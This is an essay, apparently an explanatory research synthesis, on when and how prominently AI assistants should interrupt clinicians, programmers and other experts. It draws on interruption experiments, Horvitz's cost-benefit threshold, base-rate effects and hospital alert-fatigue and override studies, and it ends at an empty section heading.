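# How often and how prominently AI assistants should interrupt experts at work

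## Live expert work and the alerts that interrupt it

AI assistants now assist people doing skilled work in real time, such as clinicians seeing patients, programmers writing code, and dispatchers handling emergency calls. Some only answer questions, while others also volunteer warnings and suggestions. An interjection is anything an assistant shows or says to a working expert without being asked. Designers in medicine and aviation faced the problem of how often to interject, and how prominently, long before language models existed.

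Suppose an emergency physician is prescribing metoclopramide, a common drug for nausea, at 10 mg into a vein up to three times a day. The patient also has Parkinson's disease. Metoclopramide can worsen Parkinson's symptoms because it blocks the action of dopamine, the signalling chemical that people with the disease already lack. An AI assistant is reading the order as the physician types. It could show a warning as soon as the physician enters the drug's name, before the dose, or it could wait until the physician goes to sign. It could also show nothing, on the assumption that the physician knows about the Parkinson's disease and has a reason for the order.

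The order is a real example from *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions* (Westbrook, Raban and colleagues, 2018), which lists it among the mistakes found in a Sydney emergency department. Doctors there still used paper charts, and no software monitored what they wrote.

Flagging such an order is harder than flagging a typo in a document, partly because of the setting. *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* (Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues, 2026) describes emergency departments as places of time pressure, clinical uncertainty and competing demands. Much of the task also exists only in the physician's head, including what the patient said a minute ago, which test is still outstanding and what comes after this order. Physicians are also skilled enough that most orders need no clinical correction. The Sydney doctors made 27 clinical errors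 in 239 medication orders, so an assistant would have had no clinical mistake to point out on at least 88% of orders. Because the physician signs the order and answers for it whatever the software showed, they have to judge each interjection rather than simply obey it, and this takes attention away from the patient.

### What an interruption costs

The cleanest measurements come from a laboratory task that needs no expertise. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014), 300 undergraduates repeatedly made seven small decisions in the order of the letters in UNRAVEL. At the U step, for example, they decided whether a character was underlined or italic, and at the R step whether it was red or yellow. The screen didn't show which step came next. Every six steps or so, a box replaced the task, and the student had to type a few characters into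 it before continuing. Typing four characters took 4.4 seconds on average, and immediately afterwards students went to the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% otherwise. Typing two characters took 2.8 seconds, about as long as a single step of the task, and still raised the error rate from 2.0% to 4.3%.

The interruptions caused extra errors only on the first step afterward. Students sometimes lost their place, but when they picked the right step they carried it out as accurately as ever. In the two-character version they were not measurably slower either, so they could not have noticed the problem from their own pace. This is a concern for designers of assistants because three seconds is roughly what it takes to read a short pop-up and click it away. However, Altmann and colleagues note that in earlier experiments people usually resumed more slowly but made no extra errors, perhaps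 because richer displays let them work out where they had been. A half-completed order form also shows people where they left off.

There is less evidence from real clinical work. In the Sydney study, observers shadowed 36 physicians for 120 hours, and a pharmacist who had not seen the observers' records checked the orders. The physicians were interrupted 9.4 times an hour while prescribing. The rate of clinical errors, such as a wrong drug or dose, was 2.82 times as high when a prescribing task was interrupted (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 6.49). The rate of legal and procedural errors, such as an unapproved abbreviation, hardly changed. Westbrook and colleagues suggest that choosing a drug is demanding while writing an abbreviation is semi-automatic, which would explain the difference.

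That is plausible, but the estimate rests on only 27 clinical errors. The same analysis gives a sixteenfold increase for doctors who had slept less than usual, which suggests that estimates based on so few errors can vary widely. The study also did not assign interruptions at random. A complicated patient may prompt more questions from nurses and also give the doctor more chances to choose the wrong drug.

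Experiments that did assign interruptions at random have not found the effect on diagnosis. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues, 2022) reports three in which medical residents diagnosed written cases. In the first, puzzles and anagrams interrupted them. In the second, they had to answer a realistic request, such as an intern's question about another patient, and could not turn back to the first half of the case afterwards. The third added time pressure. Accuracy was about the same with and without interruptions in all three experiments; in the second, the mean scores were 0.95 and 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 2. Interrupted residents in the second experiment did take longer, at 699 seconds per case against 505, though they may have spent some of the extra time writing the replies.

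These results are compatible with the Sydney ones. A written case keeps its facts on the page and a diagnosis is one judgement, whereas prescribing is a series of steps, any of which can go wrong. The experiments were also small (42, 78 and 30 residents), so they could have missed a modest effect. Experts may also be good at recovering. *Workflow interruption and nurses' mental workload in electronic health record tasks*, an observational study, linked more interruption to more errors and near errors, but the nurses corrected about 68% of the errors themselves. *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation* measured performance on the interrupting task rather than the interrupted one, and found that emergency physicians read a heart tracing no less accurately when it interrupted a student's case presentation. Klanjšek and colleagues reviewed 19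 emergency department studies, only one of which examined task errors directly, and concluded that nobody has yet established a causal link to patient harm. The evidence that interruptions make experts lose time and lose their place is fairly secure, but the evidence that they impair clinical judgement is not.

Resumption lag is the time a person needs to collect their thoughts on returning to a task. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber measured a version of it, the delay before the first edit, in about 10,000 recorded sessions of 85 programmers. Programmers began editing within a minute in only 10% of sessions and took more than half an hour in about 30%. These figures don't measure the delay caused by a pop-up, because the breaks between sessions lasted 15 minutes or longer, their causes are unknown, and a programmer who is not yet editing may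 be busy debugging.

In *Breaking the Flow*, Ma, Huang and Leach tested something closer to an on-screen assistant by showing pop-up messages to 20 computer science students as they worked on C++ problems. Messages that seemed to come from the researcher in charge added about 165 seconds to a code comprehension problem, while a seminar advertisement and a survey reminder had no significant effect. The 165 seconds include time spent reading the message, but the messages were under 100 words, so reading cannot account for most of the delay. Oddly, interruptions added the most time to the easiest of the three problems (230 seconds) and had little detectable effect on the hardest. Results for code review were mixed, and one combination of interruptions was associated with shorter times. With only 20 participants, the 165-second figure is at best a rough estimate.

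Experts never resume some interrupted tasks. *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (2018), an analysis of 4,910 logged tasks from 17 professional developers, found that the developers never went back to 29% of the tasks they had broken off or switched away from. Patient Safety Learning's *The impact of interruptions on clinical task completion*, a summary of earlier work by Westbrook's group, reports that emergency doctors delay or fail to return to a significant portion of interrupted tasks. Some of the dropped tasks may not have been worth finishing.

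Whether an alert is spoken or written also matters. In Latorella's (1998) *Effects of Modality on Interrupted Flight Deck Performance*, 14 airline pilots in a simulator received air traffic control instructions by voice or as text while they were either listening to a recording or reading a display. Pilots made the most errors in the procedure under way when a spoken instruction interrupted listening, averaging 0.96 errors, compared with 0.21 to 0.39 in the other three conditions. Text instructions avoided that problem, but pilots who were listening took about 24 seconds to start acting on one after acknowledging it, roughly twice as long as in any other condition. The sample is small and the study used a lenient significance threshold of 0.10, but the finding is still reason for caution about giving spoken advice to a dispatcher on a call.

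Most of these interruptions were unrelated to the task they interrupted, whereas an assistant's warning about metoclopramide concerns the order on the screen. The little evidence available does not show that related interruptions are less disruptive. *Investigating Interruptions* (Latorella, 1999), the full report on the simulator experiment, found no significant effect of whether the interruption resembled the interrupted task in meaning. That result comes from only 14 pilots, though, and a warning that corrects the current step may well have a different effect.

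### Rules, trained models and language models

A rule-based alert fires when a fixed condition is met. For the order above, the rule would show a warning if the drug is metoclopramide and the patient's problem list contains Parkinson's disease. Anyone can read the rule and predict what it will do. But it fires every time its condition is met, even for a specialist who has already weighed the risk, and it misses a patient whose diagnosis appears only in a scanned letter. *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* (Janumpally, Nanua and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual complaints about rule-based alerts as lack of specificity, poor timing and an incomplete picture of the clinical context.

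A machine-learned alert uses a statistical model fitted to past cases instead of a written condition. In a typical example, a hospital's model turns heart rate, temperature, blood results and other measurements into a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the alert fires when the score crosses a threshold. Nobody wrote down the combination of values that triggers the alert, so a clinician may find it hard to see why it fired. The hospital controls the threshold, and lowering it produces more alerts.

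A generative assistant uses a language model to compose its interjections from the context. Given the same order, it could find a mention of Parkinson's medication in last year's clinic letter, connect it to the metoclopramide, and write two sentences that explain the problem and propose another drug. Janumpally and colleagues contrast generative assistants with rule-based alerts on the basis of this use of context and the clinician's ability to ask a question back. But because a language model isn't limited to problems someone wrote a rule for, as a rule-based system is, it can find something to remark on in almost any order. In practice the types mix, for example when a rule triggers a warning and a language model words it. Most research on alerts concerns the rule-based kind, especially in hospitals.

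### Frequency, salience and accuracy

Frequency is how many interjections reach the expert per hour, per case or per decision. Salience is how strongly an interjection draws attention, from a quiet icon at the edge of the screen to a pop-up that stops work. The two can be set separately, so one assistant might show twenty grey icons an hour beside a physician's orders while another shows a single pop-up. It is unclear which would disturb the physician more. This cannot be determined from the studies above because in nearly all of them, people had to stop and deal with the interruption. Westbrook and colleagues defined an interruption as an outside stimulus that changes what the physician is doing, so a signal that the physician saw and ignored would not have counted.

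Designers of clinical software often work from a checklist called the "five rights", which Janumpally and colleagues describe as widely accepted. It covers an alert's content, recipient, format, channel and timing, and salience is part of format. The checklist doesn't limit how many alerts one person should receive.

The same few measures describe how well alerts work, whatever produces them. These measures are easy to confuse because each is a share of a different total.

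| Measure | Out of all… | …the share |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | orders, before any alert | that contain the problem |
| Sensitivity | orders with the problem | that the system flags |
| Specificity | orders without the problem | on which the system stays silent |
| Positive predictive value | alerts | that point to a real problem |
| Override rate | alerts | that the expert dismisses or does not act on |

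All of these measures depend on what counts as a problem, as the Sydney orders show. About 60% of the orders contained at least one error of any kind, but clinical errors were far rarer, and only 12 of the 208 errors were rated above minor severity. If an assistant had flagged all 208 errors and nothing else, its sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value would all have been perfect, yet 196 of its alerts would have concerned errors that the reviewers judged insignificant or minor. Many of those would be minor true alerts, meaning alerts that are correct but not worth the interruption. False alerts, which report problems that aren't there, lower the positive predictive value, but a minor true alert raises it as much as an important one does.

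The override rate is easy to collect, since software can log each dismissal, but hard to interpret, since the log doesn't show the reason for it. A physician may dismiss the metoclopramide warning because the patient doesn't actually have Parkinson's disease, because a specialist has already approved the drug, or because it is the fortieth warning of the shift and the physician has stopped reading them.

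When alerts come too often, experts may start to ignore them, including the important ones. This is called alert fatigue. The opposite danger is automation bias, in which experts trust the system too much and follow its wrong advice, or assume nothing is wrong because it hasn't alerted them.

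## When an interjection is worth its cost

In the metoclopramide example, the assistant can't be sure that it has found a mistake. The old clinic letter may mention Parkinson's disease only to rule it out. Let p be the chance that the problem is real. A warning about a real problem helps only if the physician heeds it, which here means reading it and changing the order, so let h be the chance of that. When both happen, the warning brings a benefit B. On average, then, showing the warning brings p × h × B. The interruption also has a cost, C, which the physician pays whether or not the problem is real. The assistant should speak when

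p × h × B > C

Dividing both sides by h × B gives a threshold for p. The assistant should speak when p is greater than C / (h × B).

B and C need a common unit. Suppose that an interruption takes one minute of the physician's time, including the time to find their place again, that preventing the mistake is worth 20 minutes, and that physicians heed 80% of warnings about real problems. With these invented numbers, the threshold is 1 / (0.8 × 20), or 6.25%. The assistant should warn at this threshold even though it expects to be wrong about 15 times out of 16.

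B is easy to overstate because it counts only the harm that the warning itself prevents, which can be much less than the harm the mistake could cause. If a pharmacist would have stopped the order before the first dose anyway, the warning prevents very little. A physician who heeds a false warning may also withhold a drug that the patient needed, and a fuller version of the rule would subtract that harm.

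### Horvitz's framework

The rule simplifies one from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft. The paper describes LookOut, a program that read each email a person opened and estimated the probability that the person wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, or do nothing. There are four possible outcomes, since the person either wants the help or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. Horvitz gave each outcome a value between 0 and 1. Plotted against the probability that the person wants help, the expected values of acting and of doing nothing are both straight lines, and the threshold is the probability at which they cross.

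Solving for that point gives a / (a + b), where a is the loss from acting when the person doesn't want help and b is the gain from acting when they do. For an interjection, a is C and b is h × B − C, because the expert loses C to the interruption even when the warning is right. Substituting these gives C / (h × B) again.

The four values change with the situation. Horvitz noted that unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold, and that a lack of help may do more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. An emergency physician is often both concentrating and in a hurry, so the framework alone doesn't determine whether the threshold should rise or fall. LookOut could also ask whether the person wanted help, which was less intrusive than acting on a wrong guess but delayed help when the guess was right. It therefore used two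 thresholds, doing nothing below the lower one, asking between them and acting above the higher one. Users could set both directly.

In the same year, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel worked out B and C for email notifications in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*. C was an average over what the user might be doing, such as writing, browsing or sitting in a meeting, weighted by the probability of each. Software inferred these probabilities from the user's calendar, keyboard and mouse use, and sounds in the office. B was the loss from the delay that the alert would prevent, which depends on when the user would have checked their email without it.

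The same arithmetic works for a laboratory result waiting in a physician's inbox. Suppose each minute of delay causes a loss of 2 units and the physician will look in 20 minutes anyway, so an immediate alert saves 40 units. If there is a 70% chance that the physician is deep in a task, when an interruption causes a loss of 50, and a 30% chance that they are browsing, when it causes a loss of 5, the expected loss from interrupting is 36.5 and the alert is just worth sending. If the physician would look in 10 minutes, the alert saves only 20 units and the software should wait.

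Horvitz and colleagues tested only part of this. Their software estimated the urgency of 200 emails, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.9 with ratings by one of the three researchers. That is encouraging, but it does not show whether users got more done. The researchers were still developing ways to assess how much an interruption would disrupt the user.

Researchers working on language-model agents still use the same basic form. *PASK* (2026) describes an assistant whose objective is the value of its help minus a weighted penalty for interrupting. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) reduces the agent's reward by a weighted penalty for using the user's attention, and also sets a fixed cap on the number of requests.

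### The same detector for an expert and a novice

In the rule, p depends on the person as well as the detector. For example, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity might monitor an expert who errs in 2% of decisions and a novice who errs in 20%.

| Per 100 decisions | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 2 | 20 |
| Errors that the detector flags | 1.8 | 18 |
| Correct decisions | 98 | 80 |
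| Correct decisions that it flags | 9.8 | 8 |
| All alerts | 11.6 | 26 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 15.5% | 69.2% |

The novice gets more than twice as many alerts as the expert, and most of them are right. The expert gets more than five false alerts for every true one, even though the detector is equally good for both. The Sydney emergency physicians, who made clinical errors in at most 11% of their orders, would fall between the two, with at most about 53% of this detector's alerts to them being right.

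Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that when danger is rare, most warnings from an automated detector are false, even if the detector is very sensitive and its threshold strict. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (2017), an article for managers of US defence programmes, traces a common disappointment with such detectors to this problem. Developers measure how often a system detects threats and how often it raises false alarms, while operators notice what share of its alarms are real.

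Warnings can become less reliable as the person receiving them becomes more skilled. Meyer and Bitan (2002), in *Why better operators receive worse warnings*, showed this in an experiment where people controlled a simulated industrial process. Better operators let fewer dangerous events occur, so a warning was generally less likely to signal real danger. By the same logic, if a trainee's error rate fell from 20% to 2%, an unchanged assistant's warnings would go from mostly right to mostly wrong.

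Suppose that preventing a typical mistake is worth 5 minutes instead of 20. The threshold for p is then 25%, and the detector's alerts are worth showing to the novice but not to the expert. The 25% threshold is the same for both people, but the detector must require more evidence before it alerts the expert. At its present setting, an alert multiplies the odds of an error by nine (90% divided by 10%). For the expert's alerts to be right as often as the novice's, an alert would have to multiply the odds by about 110. If the detector still caught 90% of errors, it could flag only 0.8% of correct decisions.

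In practice, a stricter setting also misses more errors. Suppose one catches 60% of errors and flags 1.2% of correct decisions. The expert then gets 2.4 alerts per 100 decisions, half of them correct, but 0.8 errors go unflagged, compared with 0.2 under the looser setting. These figures assume that experts' errors are as easy to detect as novices'. Experts' errors may well be subtler, which would make their alerts even less accurate.

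### What one alert costs the next

So far h has been fixed. If alert fatigue lowers it, as evidence from hospitals suggests, then each alert also reduces the benefit of later ones. If D is that lost benefit, the rule becomes p × h × B > C + D.

In the first set of numbers, C is 1, B is 20 and h is 0.8. If each alert lowers the chance that the physician heeds later alerts by one percentage point, and the effect lasts through the next ten alerts about real problems, D is 10 × 0.01 × 20, or 2 minutes, which is twice C. The threshold rises from 6.25% to 3/16, or 18.75%. An alert with a 15.5% chance of being right, like those the expert received above, meets the one-shot threshold but not this higher one.

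The same effect appears when we compare the detector's two settings. With h fixed at 0.8, the expert's net gain per 100 decisions is nearly the same under the loose setting (17.2 minutes) as under the strict one (16.8 minutes). If the larger number of alerts under the loose setting lowers h to 0.6, its net gain falls to 10 minutes and the strict setting is clearly better.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, modelled when a weather warning is worth issuing. In the standard analysis, the forecaster should warn when the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of taking precautions divided by the loss they would prevent. If precautions cost 1 and would prevent a loss of 100, the threshold is 1%. Roulston and Smith then let the share of people who comply rise with the threshold, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms. The best threshold rose to about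 30% when users were only mildly intolerant of false alarms and high-probability forecasts were about as common as low-probability ones. Under their formula, raising the threshold from 1% to 30% increased compliance from about 40% to about 79% and cut expected costs by more than half.

The saving depends heavily on the assumptions. Raising the threshold saved less than 5% when confident forecasts were rare and users were very intolerant of false alarms, because users ignored nearly all forecasts except the confident ones, which almost never came. Roulston and Smith also chose their compliance curve for illustration and described the real relationship as poorly understood. My one-point drop per alert is invented and has no better basis, so I am much more confident in the direction of the change than in its size.

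### When an interruption spoils good work

An interruption can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one, as it did for the students who lost their place in the UNRAVEL task. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *The Intervention Paradox*, though in software agents rather than people. They trained a small language model as a critic to watch other language models carry out multi-step tasks and predict which attempts would fail. When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and made it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning.

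They ran each task with and without the critic and counted two kinds of change. The recovery rate, r, is the share of tasks failed without the critic that succeeded with it. The disruption rate, d, is the share of tasks completed without the critic that failed with it. If p is now the agent's failure rate without the critic, interrupting changes the success rate by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive only when p is greater than d / (r + d).

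The critic scored 0.94 at telling failures from successes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Interrupting still did harm where agents mostly succeeded. On a set of questions that three agents answered correctly 57% to 70% of the time, even the best of four versions of the intervention left one agent's success rate unchanged and lowered the others' by 2.3 and 25.5 percentage points. In a simulated household where the agents succeeded only 6% to 16% of the time, the best versions raised success by 0.5 to 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues treat the largest gain as evidence that the intervention helped, but not of how much, because the gain was near the limit of what the experiment could detect.

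Interrupting did not always help, even when agents failed often. On a third benchmark, the agents failed more than half the time, and every version of the intervention still made them worse. In a 50-task pilot of the household simulation, r was about 12% and d was about 56%, so interrupting would help overall only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time, and it failed 89% of the time.

Better prediction would not have helped much. One agent answered 57% of questions correctly without interruptions, 51% when the critic interrupted it, and 49% when it was interrupted just as often at random. All the observed disruptions came from interrupting in the first step or two, when the agent already had the right answer. In one case, an agent correctly answered a question about a Cantonese slang term at once, was interrupted three times, and finally answered in Chinese characters when the question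 required English. Replacing the generic warning with an explanation written for the situation helped one agent a little and made another much worse.

These rates don't carry over to experts. A physician can dismiss a warning, while an agent can't refuse to have its last action undone, and a physician may have much better reason to trust the original decision. But the criterion applies to anyone. If an expert errs in 2% of decisions and an assistant corrects half of those errors, the assistant does net harm once it turns more than about 1% of the correct decisions into errors. For a novice who errs in 20% of decisions, the limit is 12.5%.

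### Putting numbers into the rule

B and C should be easy to measure in programming, because both are mostly time. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) applied Horvitz's approach to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code when a programmer pauses. A suggestion is worth showing if the programmer's chance of accepting it exceeds a threshold, which is the time spent waiting for and checking the suggestion divided by the time saved by editing it instead of writing the code from scratch. With 5 seconds of checking and 25 seconds saved, the threshold is 20%.

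Yet Mozannar and colleagues could barely predict the checking time, even with records of about 169,000 suggestions shown to 535 programmers. Their best model explained 13% of the variation, not much better than always guessing the median. They judged the other times even harder to estimate, so they predicted only whether programmers would accept a suggestion. That worked reasonably well on past data. They could have hidden 53% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91% of those. But acceptance is an imperfect substitute for benefit. When the researchers used predicted acceptance to choose how much of a correct solution to show, this method often selected a short fragment, sometimes a single word or symbol, because programmers are more likely to accept a small piece than a whole function.

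In medicine the benefit is harm avoided, which is harder to express in minutes. If B could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 minutes, the one-shot threshold ranges from 12.5% to 0.125%. The rule is then more useful for working out how much benefit a hospital's current alerts imply, so that its clinicians can judge whether they agree. If 1% of a hospital's interruptive alerts are right and its physicians heed 80% of those, the hospital is acting as if each heeded alert were worth at least 125 interruptions.

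The other input, p, comes from the model, and it is only useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the cases it gives a 10% chance turn out to be real. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model that decided when to offer help with coding, writing and everyday tasks. With a fixed threshold of 50%, the model caught 92% of the moments when help was wanted, and 72% of its offers were right. With a threshold derived from the costs of false alarms and missed help, it caught only 39%, and 60% of its offers were right. Fu and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration. After they trained the model to estimate the probabilities and corrected its outputs, cost-based thresholds did better. Language models supplied most of the judgements about when help was wanted, and much stronger models now exist, so the size of the effect may differ today.

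Calibration matters more for experts because their thresholds are small probabilities. Even after correction, the probabilities from Vasudev and colleagues' critic were off by 13 to 15 percentage points on average, more than twice the 6.25% threshold in the first example. A model can also be well calibrated for one group and poorly calibrated for another. If the detector in the table had been trained on novices, it would give a 69% chance of error when it flagged an expert's decision, but the true chance would be 15.5%.

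Rare but catastrophic errors can justify interjections even when most are false alarms. Roulston and Smith assigned costs to Aesop's fable: $60 for six villagers to spend an hour running to the flock, and $600 for three lost sheep. At those costs, the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is at least 10%, so up to 90% of his alarms could be false even if he does nothing wrong.

High stakes don't cancel the harm an alert does to later ones, though. If every alert concerned an equally grave problem, B would appear on both sides of the rule, and with the earlier one-point drop in h, the threshold could never fall below 12.5%, however large B became. The case for tolerating false alerts is strongest when the catastrophe is rare as well as grave. Suppose preventing one is worth 10,000 minutes and the chance that the alert is right is 1%. Its expected benefit is 80 minutes. The expected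 losses are 1 minute for the interruption, 2 because the physician will heed ordinary alerts less, and perhaps 10 for the small chance that a later catastrophic alert goes unheeded. The alert is therefore worth showing even though 99 out of 100 like it are false.

A second check can remove some of those false alerts before anyone sees them. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* recommends arranging detectors in tiers for this reason. If a second detector, as accurate as the first and making independent mistakes, screened the expert's 11.6 alerts per 100 decisions, about 2.6 would remain and 62% of them would be right. However, 0.38 errors would go unflagged instead of 0.2. Two language models trained on similar text also may not make independent mistakes.

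## What experts do as alerts multiply

How much each alert reduces the effectiveness of the next depends on how experts respond as alerts multiply. Hospital prescribing logs show that clinicians override most rule-based alerts. The logs are much weaker evidence of whether patients would have been better off if clinicians had followed those alerts.

### Override rates

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, considered only drug interaction alerts and estimated a pooled average override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from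 55.4% to 95.7%, so the average is a poor guide to the rate at any one hospital.

Some of this variation comes from the way researchers count. In an emergency department in Seoul, the override rate was 61.9% according to the software's log, which recorded an override if the physician left the order unchanged after an alert. For *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records instead. They found that many physicians had deleted the order when the alert appeared and then prescribed the same thing again. Counting a repeat within 48 hours as an override gave a rate of 92.9%. Of 182 alerts that the log had recorded as heeded, at least 155 were overrides. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because Park and colleagues chose 20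 alerts that physicians often overrode, and the hospital had changed its supplier of alert rules between the two measurements. But a rate taken from a log alone may well be too low.

Override rates can also rise over time. Pharmaceutical Press' *What is alert fatigue in healthcare?* (2026) cites a study of more than 611,000 drug-allergy alerts at two US hospitals, where the rate climbed to about 88% over ten years. Fatigue could explain the rise, but so could outdated entries building up in allergy lists. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (Rehr et al., 2018) examined 48 allergy alerts that intensive care staff had dismissed as inaccurate. The staff were right about 40 of them, usually because the patient had since taken the drug without a reaction. Yet they corrected only one of the allergy records during the patient's stay, so the others could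 set off the same alert again.

### Right and wrong overrides

An override is a mistake only if the alert warranted action. Park and colleagues' reviewers judged whether each of 382 alerts in the Seoul department warranted action. The alerts were passive: they appeared as text beside the order, and physicians could carry on without responding.

| | Physician heeded it | Physician overrode it | Reviewers could not decide | Total |
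|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate alerts | 13 | 15 | 0 | 28 |
| Inappropriate alerts | 8 | 340 | 6 | 354 |

Only 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically appropriate. A physician who responded correctly to every alert would have overridden the other 354 (92.7%). The physicians actually overrode 92.9%, and the reviewers judged 92.4% of their responses appropriate. Yet the physicians overrode 15 of the 28 appropriate alerts. When most alerts are wrong, good judgement leads to a high override rate, but that rate can also hide a serious failure to heed the few that are right.

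The 7.3% doesn't apply to the whole system, since Park and colleagues picked alerts they expected to be less relevant. The judgements were also hard to make. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the reviewers' initial agreement was 0.47 on whether alerts were appropriate and 0.28 on whether responses were. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

Other studies also find that a higher override rate doesn't mean a larger share of the overrides are wrong. In an outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, which Poly and colleagues include, clinicians overrode 77% of drug-allergy alerts, and reviewers considered 92% of those overrides appropriate. Clinicians overrode 60% of drug-interaction alerts, but only 12% of those overrides were appropriate. A hospital that used override rates to choose which alerts to fix first would have wrongly put drug-allergy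 alerts ahead of drug-interaction alerts.

Across the studies in Poly and colleagues' review, the share of drug-interaction overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranges from 0% to 95%. The 0% comes from 15 overrides in an intensive care study by Rehr and colleagues. The researchers examined only overrides for which staff had picked "Inaccurate warning" from a list of reasons, which made up 1% of all overrides. The reviewers also counted an override as wrong if the drug combination put the patient at any risk of the harm in question, however rare. Most of the 15 involved drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and Rehr and colleagues suggest that staff may have thought the alerts inaccurate because intensive care patients are already closely monitored. A reviewer who considered that monitoring might have approved several of the overrides.

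Few studies track whether patients came to harm. Five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review did, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events. O'Sullivan and colleagues found clinical outcomes in only five of 44 studies. The benefit of a typical alert seems to be small. Pharmaceutical Press cites a US analysis of 279,476 prescriptions that triggered an alert. It estimated that the alerts prevented 402 adverse drug events, or about one per 700 prescriptions.

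### Defining alert fatigue

A physician can wrongly override the first alert of the day, so a wrong override isn't necessarily a sign of fatigue. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) searched 22 systematic reviews for an operational definition of alert fatigue, meaning explicit criteria for deciding whether it is present. They found only one, in a 2017 review that used the number of alerts as a proxy. That definition can't show whether more alerts cause more fatigue, because it assumes they do. Twelve of the reviews reported how many alerts fired and ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

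Ray and colleagues use the outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues to show why a definition matters. If clinicians there had stopped paying attention to alerts in general, override rates should have been similar for every type of alert. The rates differed, so clinicians may instead have underestimated the danger of drug interactions in particular. In that case, stating the severity more clearly might help more than making those alerts more selective, which could also remove some that were needed.

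Ray and colleagues propose to measure alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences. This would distinguish a physician who rightly ignores bad alerts from one who has begun to ignore good ones. They say the measure still needs testing. It would also be laborious to use, because someone has to judge whether each response was appropriate, and the reviewers in Seoul often disagreed about that. And it would miss doctors who were already tired of alerts when measurement began. With a newly installed assistant, a hospital can avoid part of that problem by taking the baseline from the first weeks of use, although staff may bring habits from older systems.

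### Overload and desensitisation

Researchers have proposed two main mechanisms for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort, so they miss what is relevant. The other is desensitisation, in which they respond less to an alert the more often they see it. Overload calls for fewer uninformative alerts, while desensitisation might call for retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

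*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations, overload and desensitisation, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians had received about 1.27 million reminders, such as to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. If overload was the cause, clinicians with more work, more complex work or more uninformative alerts should have accepted a smaller share. There were too many alerts to check by hand, so the researchers treated an alert as probably uninformative if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. If desensitisation was the cause, acceptance of a new reminder should have peaked early and then declined.

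The results mostly supported overload as the explanation, although clinicians who saw more patients accepted about the same share of their reminders as those who saw fewer. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats.

The first of these figures gives a rough idea of how much an extra alert reduces the response to others. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. Raising that to 4.2 would multiply the number of reminders by 1.31 and the share accepted by 0.70, so the clinician would accept about 8% fewer reminders in total. But the confidence interval for the 0.70 runs from 0.60 to 0.82, which is consistent with anything from a 21% fall in the total to an 8% rise. The calculation also assumes that the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance.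 Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and didn't change how many reminders anyone received. They adjusted for how many illnesses the patients had, but sicker patients may still have taken up attention in ways the records don't capture. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted a larger share of their reminders, which contradicts a simple overload theory.

The test of desensitisation was much weaker. Only six new reminders had enough data, from 46 clinicians. The only one that showed the early peak and decline was a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. The clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have ignored a new one from the start because it looked like the others. Acceptance of drug alerts had little room to decline, since the median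 clinician accepted none.

When clinicians had overridden a reminder once, they overrode 87.9% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it the first time. Desensitisation would produce this pattern, but so would clinicians sticking to a sound first decision.

Ancker and colleagues cite a study by Embi and Leonard that supports desensitisation. Doctors in the study received alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial, and their response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The evidence is stronger for overload from alerts that arrive together, but nobody has ruled out desensitisation.

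### How clinicians describe it

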